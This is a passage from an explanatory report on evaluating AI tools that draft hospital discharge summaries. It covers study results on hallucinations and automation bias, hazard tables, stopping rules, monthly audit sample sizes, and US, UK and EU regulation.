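- The physicians reported only what they noticed. If automation bias made them overlook errors, it also made the drafts look safer.
- They gave feedback on 40% of the drafts they used but only 7% of those they didn't use. The drafts that they rejected, perhaps because of errors, hardly count in the result.

Voluntary feedback also tends to decline. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes a Belgian hospital where clinicians gave less feedback on a similar assistant after the pilot ended, although more than half of them used it at least weekly.

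The physicians felt that the tool saved them more than ten minutes per summary, but the record system's logs showed that the median time fell by 2.9 minutes, from 10.7 before the pilot to 7.8 during it. Only seven physicians had matching earlier data, and the difference could be due to chance. Stanford suggests that the saving felt larger because checking a draft feels like less effort than writing from scratch.

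Average burnout fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4, a drop unlikely to be due to chance alone. But the pilot had no comparison group, so the drop could also have come from a lighter season on the ward or from the physicians' enthusiasm for a tool their colleagues had built.

The tool stayed in routine use until April 2026, when Stanford replaced it with a similar one from its record system's supplier. The safety results don't apply to the new tool.

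### Would a clinician sign it?

*Clinician Acceptance of Large Language Model–Generated Discharge Summaries* (Goldsmith, Arribas and colleagues, *JAMA Network Open*, 2026) describes a larger study in London. Clinicians were asked what they would do with a draft, not observed using one. Physicians compared 649 clinician-written and 645 model-written summaries with the full records of stays at five London sites. GPT-4o mini, a small model, wrote the drafts using a prompt that clinicians helped write. *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial* (Yesil, 2026) reports the main results.

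| Summaries scoring 3 or higher for potential harm | Model | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical summary | 26.2% | 45.1% |
| Requested actions and plan after discharge | 26.8% | 51.5% |

The physicians were also 22 percentage points more likely to say they would sign the model's summary with minor edits or none. This is the strongest result in favor of drafting tools so far, and it comes from far more summaries than the other comparisons. The comparison covered the plan and requested actions, which family doctors rely on most.

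The study reviewed old records and did not test the summaries in live use. The reviewers had the full record and were asked to judge the summaries, while a doctor at the end of a shift has less time and less reason to look for faults. Willingness to sign is also an ambiguous measure of safety, because automation bias would raise it too. The median stay was three days, so the results provide little evidence about long stays.

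The potential-harm scores are high for both groups. If half of ordinary discharge plans really carried a meaningful risk, outperforming clinicians would be a low standard, and a hospital should not assume that a tool that meets it is safe.

### A tool that reads one note in seventeen

A tool built into the record system may perform much worse than one that researchers have tuned for a trial. Bodanki, Capone and colleagues evaluated Epic's IP Insights, which summarizes inpatients' records, at the seven hospitals of New York's Mount Sinai system. Their August 2026 preprint, described in Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), covers 706 summaries from 445 hospital encounters.

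On average, the tool used only 5.8% of the patient's notes. Many notes repeat each other, so it could have captured a larger share of the information. But in the Columbia data, covering the hospital course took at least half of the notes on average.

An automatic detector split 671 of the summaries into 40,452 small facts and flagged 11.79% of them as hallucinations, or about seven per summary. This rate is uncertain because the researchers validated the detector on only five summaries, containing 295 facts. It disagreed with physicians on 3% of those facts. If it disagreed equally often on the larger set, and always in the same direction, the true rate could be from about 9% to 15%.

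When the researchers had the tool summarize the same record twice, the two summaries had the same meaning in only 37.9% of 385 pairs. A hospital that reviews one draft per stay therefore hasn't tested the draft a clinician will see after running the tool again.

In a survey, 45.9% of clinicians were comfortable relying on the output with little verification. Yesil Science reads this as skepticism, since more than half were not comfortable. For patient safety, the 45.9% are more worrying, because they would check little in a text where the detector flagged about one fact in eight. The figures don't show how many of these errors reached a signed document.

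### What each outcome can show

The five studies measured different things, and none measured the effect on patients after discharge.

| Outcome | What the studies measured | Could they detect a difference? |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved | Stanford: 10.7 minutes before, 7.8 during | No, with only seven physicians |
| Edit distance | New York University: 31.5% of the model's text changed, 44.8% of the physicians' | Yes |
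| Errors left after signing | New York University: raters' comparisons. Pediatric trial: 20 of 44 errors left | Common errors, yes. Serious errors, no |
| Corrections by family doctors | Not measured | – |
| Readmissions | Not measured | – |

Errors that remain in the signed summary are the most useful of these measures for judging safety, but to find them someone has to compare the summary with the patient's record, which takes as long as any clinician review.

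Corrections by family doctors are easier to collect. A hospital can count how often a practice calls or writes to query a summary. This count includes only errors that a family doctor can recognize. The doctor would query a summary that lists two anticoagulants, but not one that leaves out pending cultures. The count can also rise because the hospital has made it easier to ask.

Readmissions matter most to patients but depend on much more than the summary. Suppose 15% of patients return within a month and better summaries lower this to 14%. A trial would need about 20,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the change. Two groups the size of the Stanford pilot, with 384 discharges each, could reliably detect only a fall to about 8% or lower, a much larger drop than better summaries are likely to achieve. A small trial that finds no change in readmissions therefore does not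 show that the tool is safe.

Randomized trials of live use are starting. A trial listing on Syfrah describes one at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota, where three cardiology services will randomly assign patients to model-assisted or standard discharge summaries. The Stanford pilot had no such comparison group.

### Is a signature enough?

Hospitals that use drafting tools usually present the clinician's signature as the safeguard. Chelsea and Westminster, a London hospital trust, has used a drafting tool since August 2025. Hospital + Healthcare's *NHS hospital pilots AI in discharge summaries* (2025) reports that a medical expert responsible for the patient fully reviews the document before anyone uses it. EMJ's *Health + AI Tech Show* reports that the tool is a Class I medical device, the lowest-risk category.

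The argument for relying on sign-off is reasonable. Senior doctors have long signed text that trainees wrote, and the person who treated the patient knows things that no checker can find in the notes. The pediatric trial gives the argument some support, since the doctors removed most of the invented content. Handwritten summaries are also handled by only one person, and reviewers find many errors in them.

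According to Digital Health's *Doctors raise safety concerns about AI discharge summary tool* (2026), the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners want more evidence of safety before the health service introduces the Chelsea and Westminster tool nationally. A commentary in Medical Economics (2026) on tools that write notes from recorded consultations argues that people are tempted to stop checking a tool that is right almost every time. In a pilot at the University of California, Davis, 94.7% of the notes had no serious errors, and doctors signed nearly 15% without any edits. Some of those unedited notes may have been correct and carefully read, so the 15% doesn't show how many doctors had stopped checking.

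Physicians at Stanford spent a median of 7.8 minutes on a summary with the drafting tool. The Wisconsin reviewers who tested the PDSQI-9 scale needed 10 to 11 minutes to read three to five clinic notes and rate one summary of them. So 7.8 minutes is too short to compare a draft with the notes from a whole hospital stay, and clinicians have to rely on memory for most statements.

Physician sign-off works when the physician has looked after the patient all week, but badly when they have just taken over. April Liang, a Stanford physician and co-author of the pilot study, found the drafts most helpful for complex patients with long stays whom she had met shortly before discharge, because the drafts included things she wasn't fully aware of. One mentioned an anemia that the family doctor needed to know about. But a physician who learns about the anemia from the draft can't tell from memory whether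 it is true, so sign-off is weakest for the patients whose drafts Liang found most helpful.

Sign-off also makes the clinician responsible for errors, although the supplier determines how often drafts are wrong and the hospital determines how many patients the clinician has to discharge before the end of the shift. A heavier patient load would first reduce the time for checking drafts. The Stanford researchers warn, according to the medical reference service epocrates, that the benefit could disappear if hospitals respond to it by giving physicians more patients.

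A hospital that relies on clinicians to catch errors before signing summaries should know what share of errors its own clinicians catch. It should also give them enough review time to catch the errors that would otherwise make the tool worse than writing summaries by hand.

### Designs that make checking easier

**Links to the source.** Epic has added links to its drafts, so a physician can check "Started apixaban" against note N1 in seconds instead of searching the record. Links should be particularly useful for catching wrongly expanded abbreviations, because the physician would see the original "MS". They help less when the linked note is out of date, and not at all with facts that the draft leaves out. They also help only if people open them, which a hospital can measure from its logs.

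An omission detector can show the physician, beside the draft summary, a list of facts that may be missing from it, such as "Blood cultures sent, results pending". The list has to be short, because a busy physician will soon stop reading one that is mostly irrelevant.

If a draft leaves a blank for the name of whoever will check the cultures, the record system can block signing until someone fills it in. Required fields like this suit a few facts that matter for almost every patient. With twenty of them, people would type anything to get past them.

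Because the pediatric doctors missed most of the wrong expansions, a tool should keep an ambiguous abbreviation as the clinician wrote it or print the original beside the expansion.

MedAgentBrief wrote its drafts overnight, so they couldn't include anything that happened on the day of discharge, such as a decision to stop a drug. The record system can list the notes and orders written since the draft.

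In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine eye doctors answered 144 patients' questions about cataract surgery by writing from scratch, editing a model's draft directly or telling the model what to change. Giving instructions took less effort than direct editing, but it was less precise and introduced errors. A physician who asks the model to "add the cultures" to a discharge summary has to reread the whole draft, because other sentences may have changed.

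In Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*, the hospital advises that users need to know which types of error a tool makes, as well as that it makes errors. A tired doctor can follow the instruction "check every expanded abbreviation", but not "review carefully".

There is little evidence yet that any of these designs reduces errors in signed summaries. Flags on unsupported sentences made little difference in Bedi and colleagues' small trial, and Small and colleagues note that nobody has shown whether disclaimers about hallucinations or a required statement that the clinician has checked the text improve the result. A hospital can use the planted-error test to find out, giving half of its clinicians drafts with links or lists and the other half the same drafts without them.

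## Deciding on release and monitoring afterwards

Before seeing any test results, a hospital considering a drafting tool can list the errors that would do serious harm and set a maximum acceptable rate for each. If any error is more frequent than that, good results on the others can't make up for it.

### A hazard table for the invented patient

Suppose the invented patient is also allergic to penicillin, and the hospital discharges 20,000 patients a year, 1,000 of them with a new anticoagulant. The rates in the table are examples, and each hospital has to set its own.

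| Hazard | Severity | Check that can detect it | Evidence before release | Acceptable rate in signed summaries | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anticoagulant reversed ("Stopped apixaban") | Stroke or bleeding, possibly fatal | A program compares drugs in the summary with the discharge prescriptions | No reversal in 300 drafts for patients with a new anticoagulant, and the program catches 30 of 30 planted reversals | 1 in 1,000 of these patients | The record system fills in all drug changes |
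| Pending test lost (blood cultures) | Untreated infection, possibly fatal | A program compares the summary with the laboratory's list of outstanding results | None lost in 300 stays with a pending test | 1 in 100 of these patients | The record system inserts the list and asks who will check each result |
| Allergy dropped (penicillin) | Severe allergic reaction, possibly fatal | A program compares the summary with the record's allergy list | None dropped in 300 drafts for patients with an allergy, and the program catches 30 of 30 planted omissions | 1 in 1,000 of these patients | The record system prints the allergy list |
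| Another patient's fact inserted ("Takes warfarin") | From harmless to fatal, and a breach of privacy | A claim check against the notes, and a program that confirms the patient number on every source note | None in any test | None | Clinicians write by hand until someone finds the cause |

The rate for anticoagulants comes from multiplying two results. By the rule of three, up to 1% of drafts could still reverse the drug after 300 clean ones, and the program could still miss up to 10% of reversals after catching all 30 planted ones. If both were true, the program would miss a reversal for 0.1% of these patients, or one a year, and the clinician might still catch it. The calculation assumes that the tool's own errors are as easy to catch as planted ones. It also fails if a doctor entered the wrong prescription, because the program would accept a draft with the same mistake.

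Pending tests get a looser limit because they often have a second safeguard that wrong sentences in a summary lack. For example, laboratories usually phone the hospital about a positive blood culture.

No sample can prove that summaries never contain facts from another patient, so a limit of "none" works as a rule for stopping when one is found. The claim check would also pass such a fact if somebody had filed the other patient's note in this patient's record.

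Suppose the evaluation goes well, except that 14% of the drafts for patients with pending tests omit those tests. Instead of rejecting the tool, the hospital can fall back on having the record system insert the list of pending tests, and repeat that part of the evaluation. The reviewers should then look for contradictions, because a narrative that reads "Blood cultures negative" above a list that shows them as pending may be worse than either alone.

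The table covers only errors that someone foresaw. The hospital therefore also needs a limit on serious errors of any kind. A reasonable limit is the rate in summaries its clinicians write themselves. This is a minimum standard, because those summaries contain serious errors too.

### Silent running, one unit, wider use

During silent running, the tool drafts a summary for every discharge, but nobody treating the patient sees it. Clinicians still write their own, so the drafts can't hurt anyone, and reviewers can compare each draft with the clinician's summary of the same stay. Silent running also shows whether the right notes reach the tool in time. A test on past stays can hide missing notes, because by then the record includes notes that doctors wrote after the tool would have produced its draft.

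The imaginary hospital discharges about 385 patients a week, so it can collect 300 random drafts within days, but 300 drafts for patients with a new anticoagulant take more than three and a half months. It can generate some of those drafts from past stays if it removes every note written after the time the draft would have been written.

One unit then starts to use the drafts, and reviewers check every signed summary at first. Stanford's pilot on 24 beds had about 38 discharges a week. If two reviewers each read every summary, at 11 minutes per summary, they would need about 14 hours a week in total. This is the first stage that tests the clinicians as well as the tool.

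The hospital should write its stopping rules before the stage begins, because people who have worked on a tool for a year can always find a reason why the latest error was an exception. For example, it could pause the tool if:

- one signed summary contains a fact from another patient
- two signed summaries in the unit reverse a decision about an anticoagulant
- clinicians catch fewer than half of the errors in a planted-error test, the break-even rate in the earlier example.

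The rules should also name a person who can switch the tool off without calling a meeting, and wards need a template ready for writing summaries by hand when that happens.

The hospital can extend use a few wards at a time, in random order, so that the wards still waiting serve as a comparison group. Specialties with long or unusual stays first need a test on a sample of their own drafts. A supplier's results from other hospitals can't replace this local test.

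### Retesting after a change

A tool may change within months of passing its evaluation. Many products run on another company's language model, which that company can update on its own schedule. The hospital can also change the tool's behavior by changing the notes it reads, even if the tool itself stays the same.

| Change | What could go wrong | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Drafts become shorter and lose follow-up plans | The whole hazard table |
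| New prompt | An instruction to be concise removes pending tests | The whole hazard table, starting with omissions |
| New note template | Ward staff record test results in a type of note that the tool does not read | Fresh drafts from stays that use the new template |
| New group of patients | The tool meets stays longer than any it has handled | A local sample from that group |

When the model or prompt changes, the hospital can run the old and new versions on the same fixed set of stays and have reviewers read only the drafts that differ in a drug, test, allergy or plan. This set can't be used to test a new note template, because all its notes have the old layout.

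A hospital can retest an updated system only if it knows about the update. Its contract can require the supplier to give notice of updates and keep the old version running until the retest is finished.

### Finding errors after release

The best way to estimate how often serious errors occur is to have reviewers compare a random sample of signed summaries with the notes. Reviewing summaries flagged by an automated checker finds more errors per hour, but the number found depends on the checker as well as the drafting tool. If that number doubles, the drafts may have become worse or someone may have changed the flagging threshold.

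Family doctors can report errors if the summary gives an address for corrections. To also find tests that the summary omitted, the hospital could each month phone the practices of 20 patients who left with a test pending and ask whether anyone has seen the result.

Staff should report incidents, including near misses that a clinician caught before signing. The hospital has to keep the draft, the signed text, the notes as they stood at drafting time, and the model and prompt versions. Without these records, an investigator can't tell whether the tool or the clinician introduced the error.

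One hospital may see a rare error only once, so it helps to report errors to an outside organization as well. ECRI, an American patient safety nonprofit, has taken confidential reports of problems with medical technology since 1972. It extended its reporting network to AI in August 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). ECRI's staff investigate each report, tell the sender what they found, and warn manufacturers, hospitals and regulators if they identify a hazard.

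ECRI also surveyed 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the past year, 31% had come across an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure, even though most respondents' jobs involve knowing about errors. Nine percent said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The survey covered every kind of AI tool, and its small sample may not represent hospitals as a whole.

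A hospital can't calculate an error rate from incident reports, because it doesn't know how many errors went unreported. A month without reports may mean that the summaries are good or that staff have stopped checking them.

### How many summaries to audit each month

Suppose that 1% of signed summaries had a serious error at release, and the hospital wants to notice if the rate rises to 3%. It must choose how many summaries to read each month and how many serious errors will trigger an investigation. By the usual standard, these numbers should lead to an investigation in at most 5% of months when the rate is still 1%, and in at least 80% of months when it is 3%.

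The chance of finding exactly k errors in n summaries, when each has a probability p of containing one, is:

Chance of k errors = (number of ways to choose k summaries from n) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

Adding up these chances for different values of n gives a minimum of 262 summaries, with an alarm at six errors. The reviewers would find an average of 2.6 errors a month at an error rate of 1%, and 7.9 at 3%.

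| Summaries a month | Alarm level | Alarm in a month at 1% | Alarm in a month at 3% | Average months until the alarm | Extra dangerous summaries by then | Reviewers' hours a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 errors | 1.4% | 19% | 5.3 | 176 | 18 |
| 100 | 4 errors | 1.8% | 35% | 2.8 | 94 | 37 |
| 262 | 6 errors | 5.0% | 80% | 1.3 | 42 | 96 |

A hospital that audits 50 summaries a month saves 78 hours of reviewing but would send out about 134 more dangerous summaries before it noticed that their rate had risen from 1% to 3%. The hours assume that two reviewers spend 11 minutes each on a summary. With 1,667 discharges a month, the rise would add 33 dangerous summaries a month.

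Even the largest audit has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, so an alarm should lead to a second sample straight away, not an automatic shutdown. Reviewers also miss errors. If they find only 60% of the serious ones, a rise in the serious error rate from 1% to 3% looks like a rise from 0.6% to 1.8%, and the chance of reaching the six-error alarm threshold falls from 80% to 33%.

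The programs in the hazard table can check every signed summary, so the hospital can reserve its reviewers for errors that no program covers.

### The United States

The FDA, the American regulator of drugs and medical devices, updated its guidance on decision-support software in January 2026. Faruq and Deoras (2026), two FDA officials, set out the legal test in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*. Software is not a medical device if it meets four criteria:

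1. It does not analyze medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions, or offers recommendations, without replacing the professional's judgment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for what it recommends.

The FDA lists patient summaries such as "discharge papers" among the functions that can meet the test for software that is not a device. Its examples are software that recommends assessments before discharge and software that gathers possible care instructions, medication needs and follow-up to help a clinician assemble the papers. Neither example involves a language model writing a hospital course. At a public meeting in March, FDA official Aneesh Deoras said that software using a language model may meet the fourth criterion if it sufficiently enables independent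 review. A tool that drafts summaries for clinicians and links each statement to its note is therefore probably not a device, but software that gives recommendations directly to patients is.

The fourth criterion does little about omissions, since a physician can't review the source of a fact that isn't in the draft. The FDA recommends that software tell the user about missing or unexpected input data, and that suppliers describe in plain language how they validated the product and on which patients. A hospital can ask for these descriptions. But the recommendations aren't binding, and the FDA doesn't specify which usability tests would show that clinicians can review the basis for the software's output.

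The rules may change. In August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that sets no policy. It leaves open which functions are devices, according to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA asked for comments on whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for strong monitoring afterwards, and on how makers should detect updates to another company's model. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* lists the monitoring options as repeating the original tests, having independent clinicians review samples, and watching for drift. Groups representing care providers want the FDA to make developers responsible for safety and performance, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers,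 not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*.

In September 2025 the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, published guidance on AI. It recommends that hospitals set up an AI oversight body, obtain suppliers' test results, monitor quality in proportion to risk, train staff and report safety events confidentially. The guidance is voluntary, and hospitals choose the sample size, the acceptable error rate and whether to stop using a tool.

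### The United Kingdom

Britain's device regulator, the MHRA, reached a similar position in July 2026. *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) covers tools that turn speech into text, many of which also read the patient's record. The MHRA does not count a product as a medical device if it only drafts a discharge summary from existing information for a clinician to review and edit. The product becomes a device if it also suggests diagnoses or treatments, or if its maker advertises that it guides diagnosis. The same reasoning presumably applies to a tool that reads only the notes.

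The Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* objects that these tools do more than transcribe, because they decide what is important enough to include. This is a good objection for discharge summaries, where leaving out the cultures is such a decision. But Class I registration, which the health service previously required of suppliers on its approved list, offered limited protection, since only higher classes need certification by an outside body.

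Two clinical safety standards apply to digital products in the English health service, whether or not they are medical devices, as the law firm Bird & Bird's *Ambient scribing in the NHS* notes. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that DCB0129 requires the maker to manage clinical risks, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer. DCB0160 requires the hospital to assess and manage the risks of introducing and using the product.

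For tools that write notes from conversations, NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* requires the hospital to have a safety case (a reasoned argument, with evidence, that the product is safe enough), a hazard log and a monitoring framework. The hospital must audit documents regularly, collect monitoring data independently of the supplier, and review changes in what the product does. These duties also apply during pilots, which may last up to four months. The hazard table could form the core of the hazard log, but the hospital would have to set its own acceptable rates and sample sizes.

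The national review explains that health bodies currently only have to "have regard to" the standards, although NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* calls them legally required. Newer laws allow the government to demand full compliance, including from suppliers, and future versions of the standards will probably use that power. The current versions date from 2018, and NHS England acknowledges that they don't deal adequately with AI. Its consultation on revising them closed on September 11, 2026.

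### The European Union

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software is a device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis or treatment. If it supplies information for such decisions, it generally belongs in Class IIa or higher, and an outside body has to assess it. It is unclear whether software that drafts discharge summaries counts. Citeline's *AI Clinical Summarization Tools Sit In 'Regulatory Grey Area', Experts Warn* reports that the EU has no concrete guidance on summarizing tools, and that some experts want it to adopt a category like the FDA's.

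The answer also determines what the AI Act requires. An AI system that is a medical device needing outside assessment counts as high-risk under the act. Its maker must meet requirements on data, documentation, accuracy and human oversight, and the hospital must follow the instructions for use, assign trained people to oversee the system and monitor how it works. These duties don't apply to medical devices until August 2027. If the tool isn't a device, they probably won't apply, and the hospital decides for itself how to test it.

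EU device rules also apply in Northern Ireland, so a hospital in Belfast can't rely on MHRA's example to conclude that its drafting tool is not a device.
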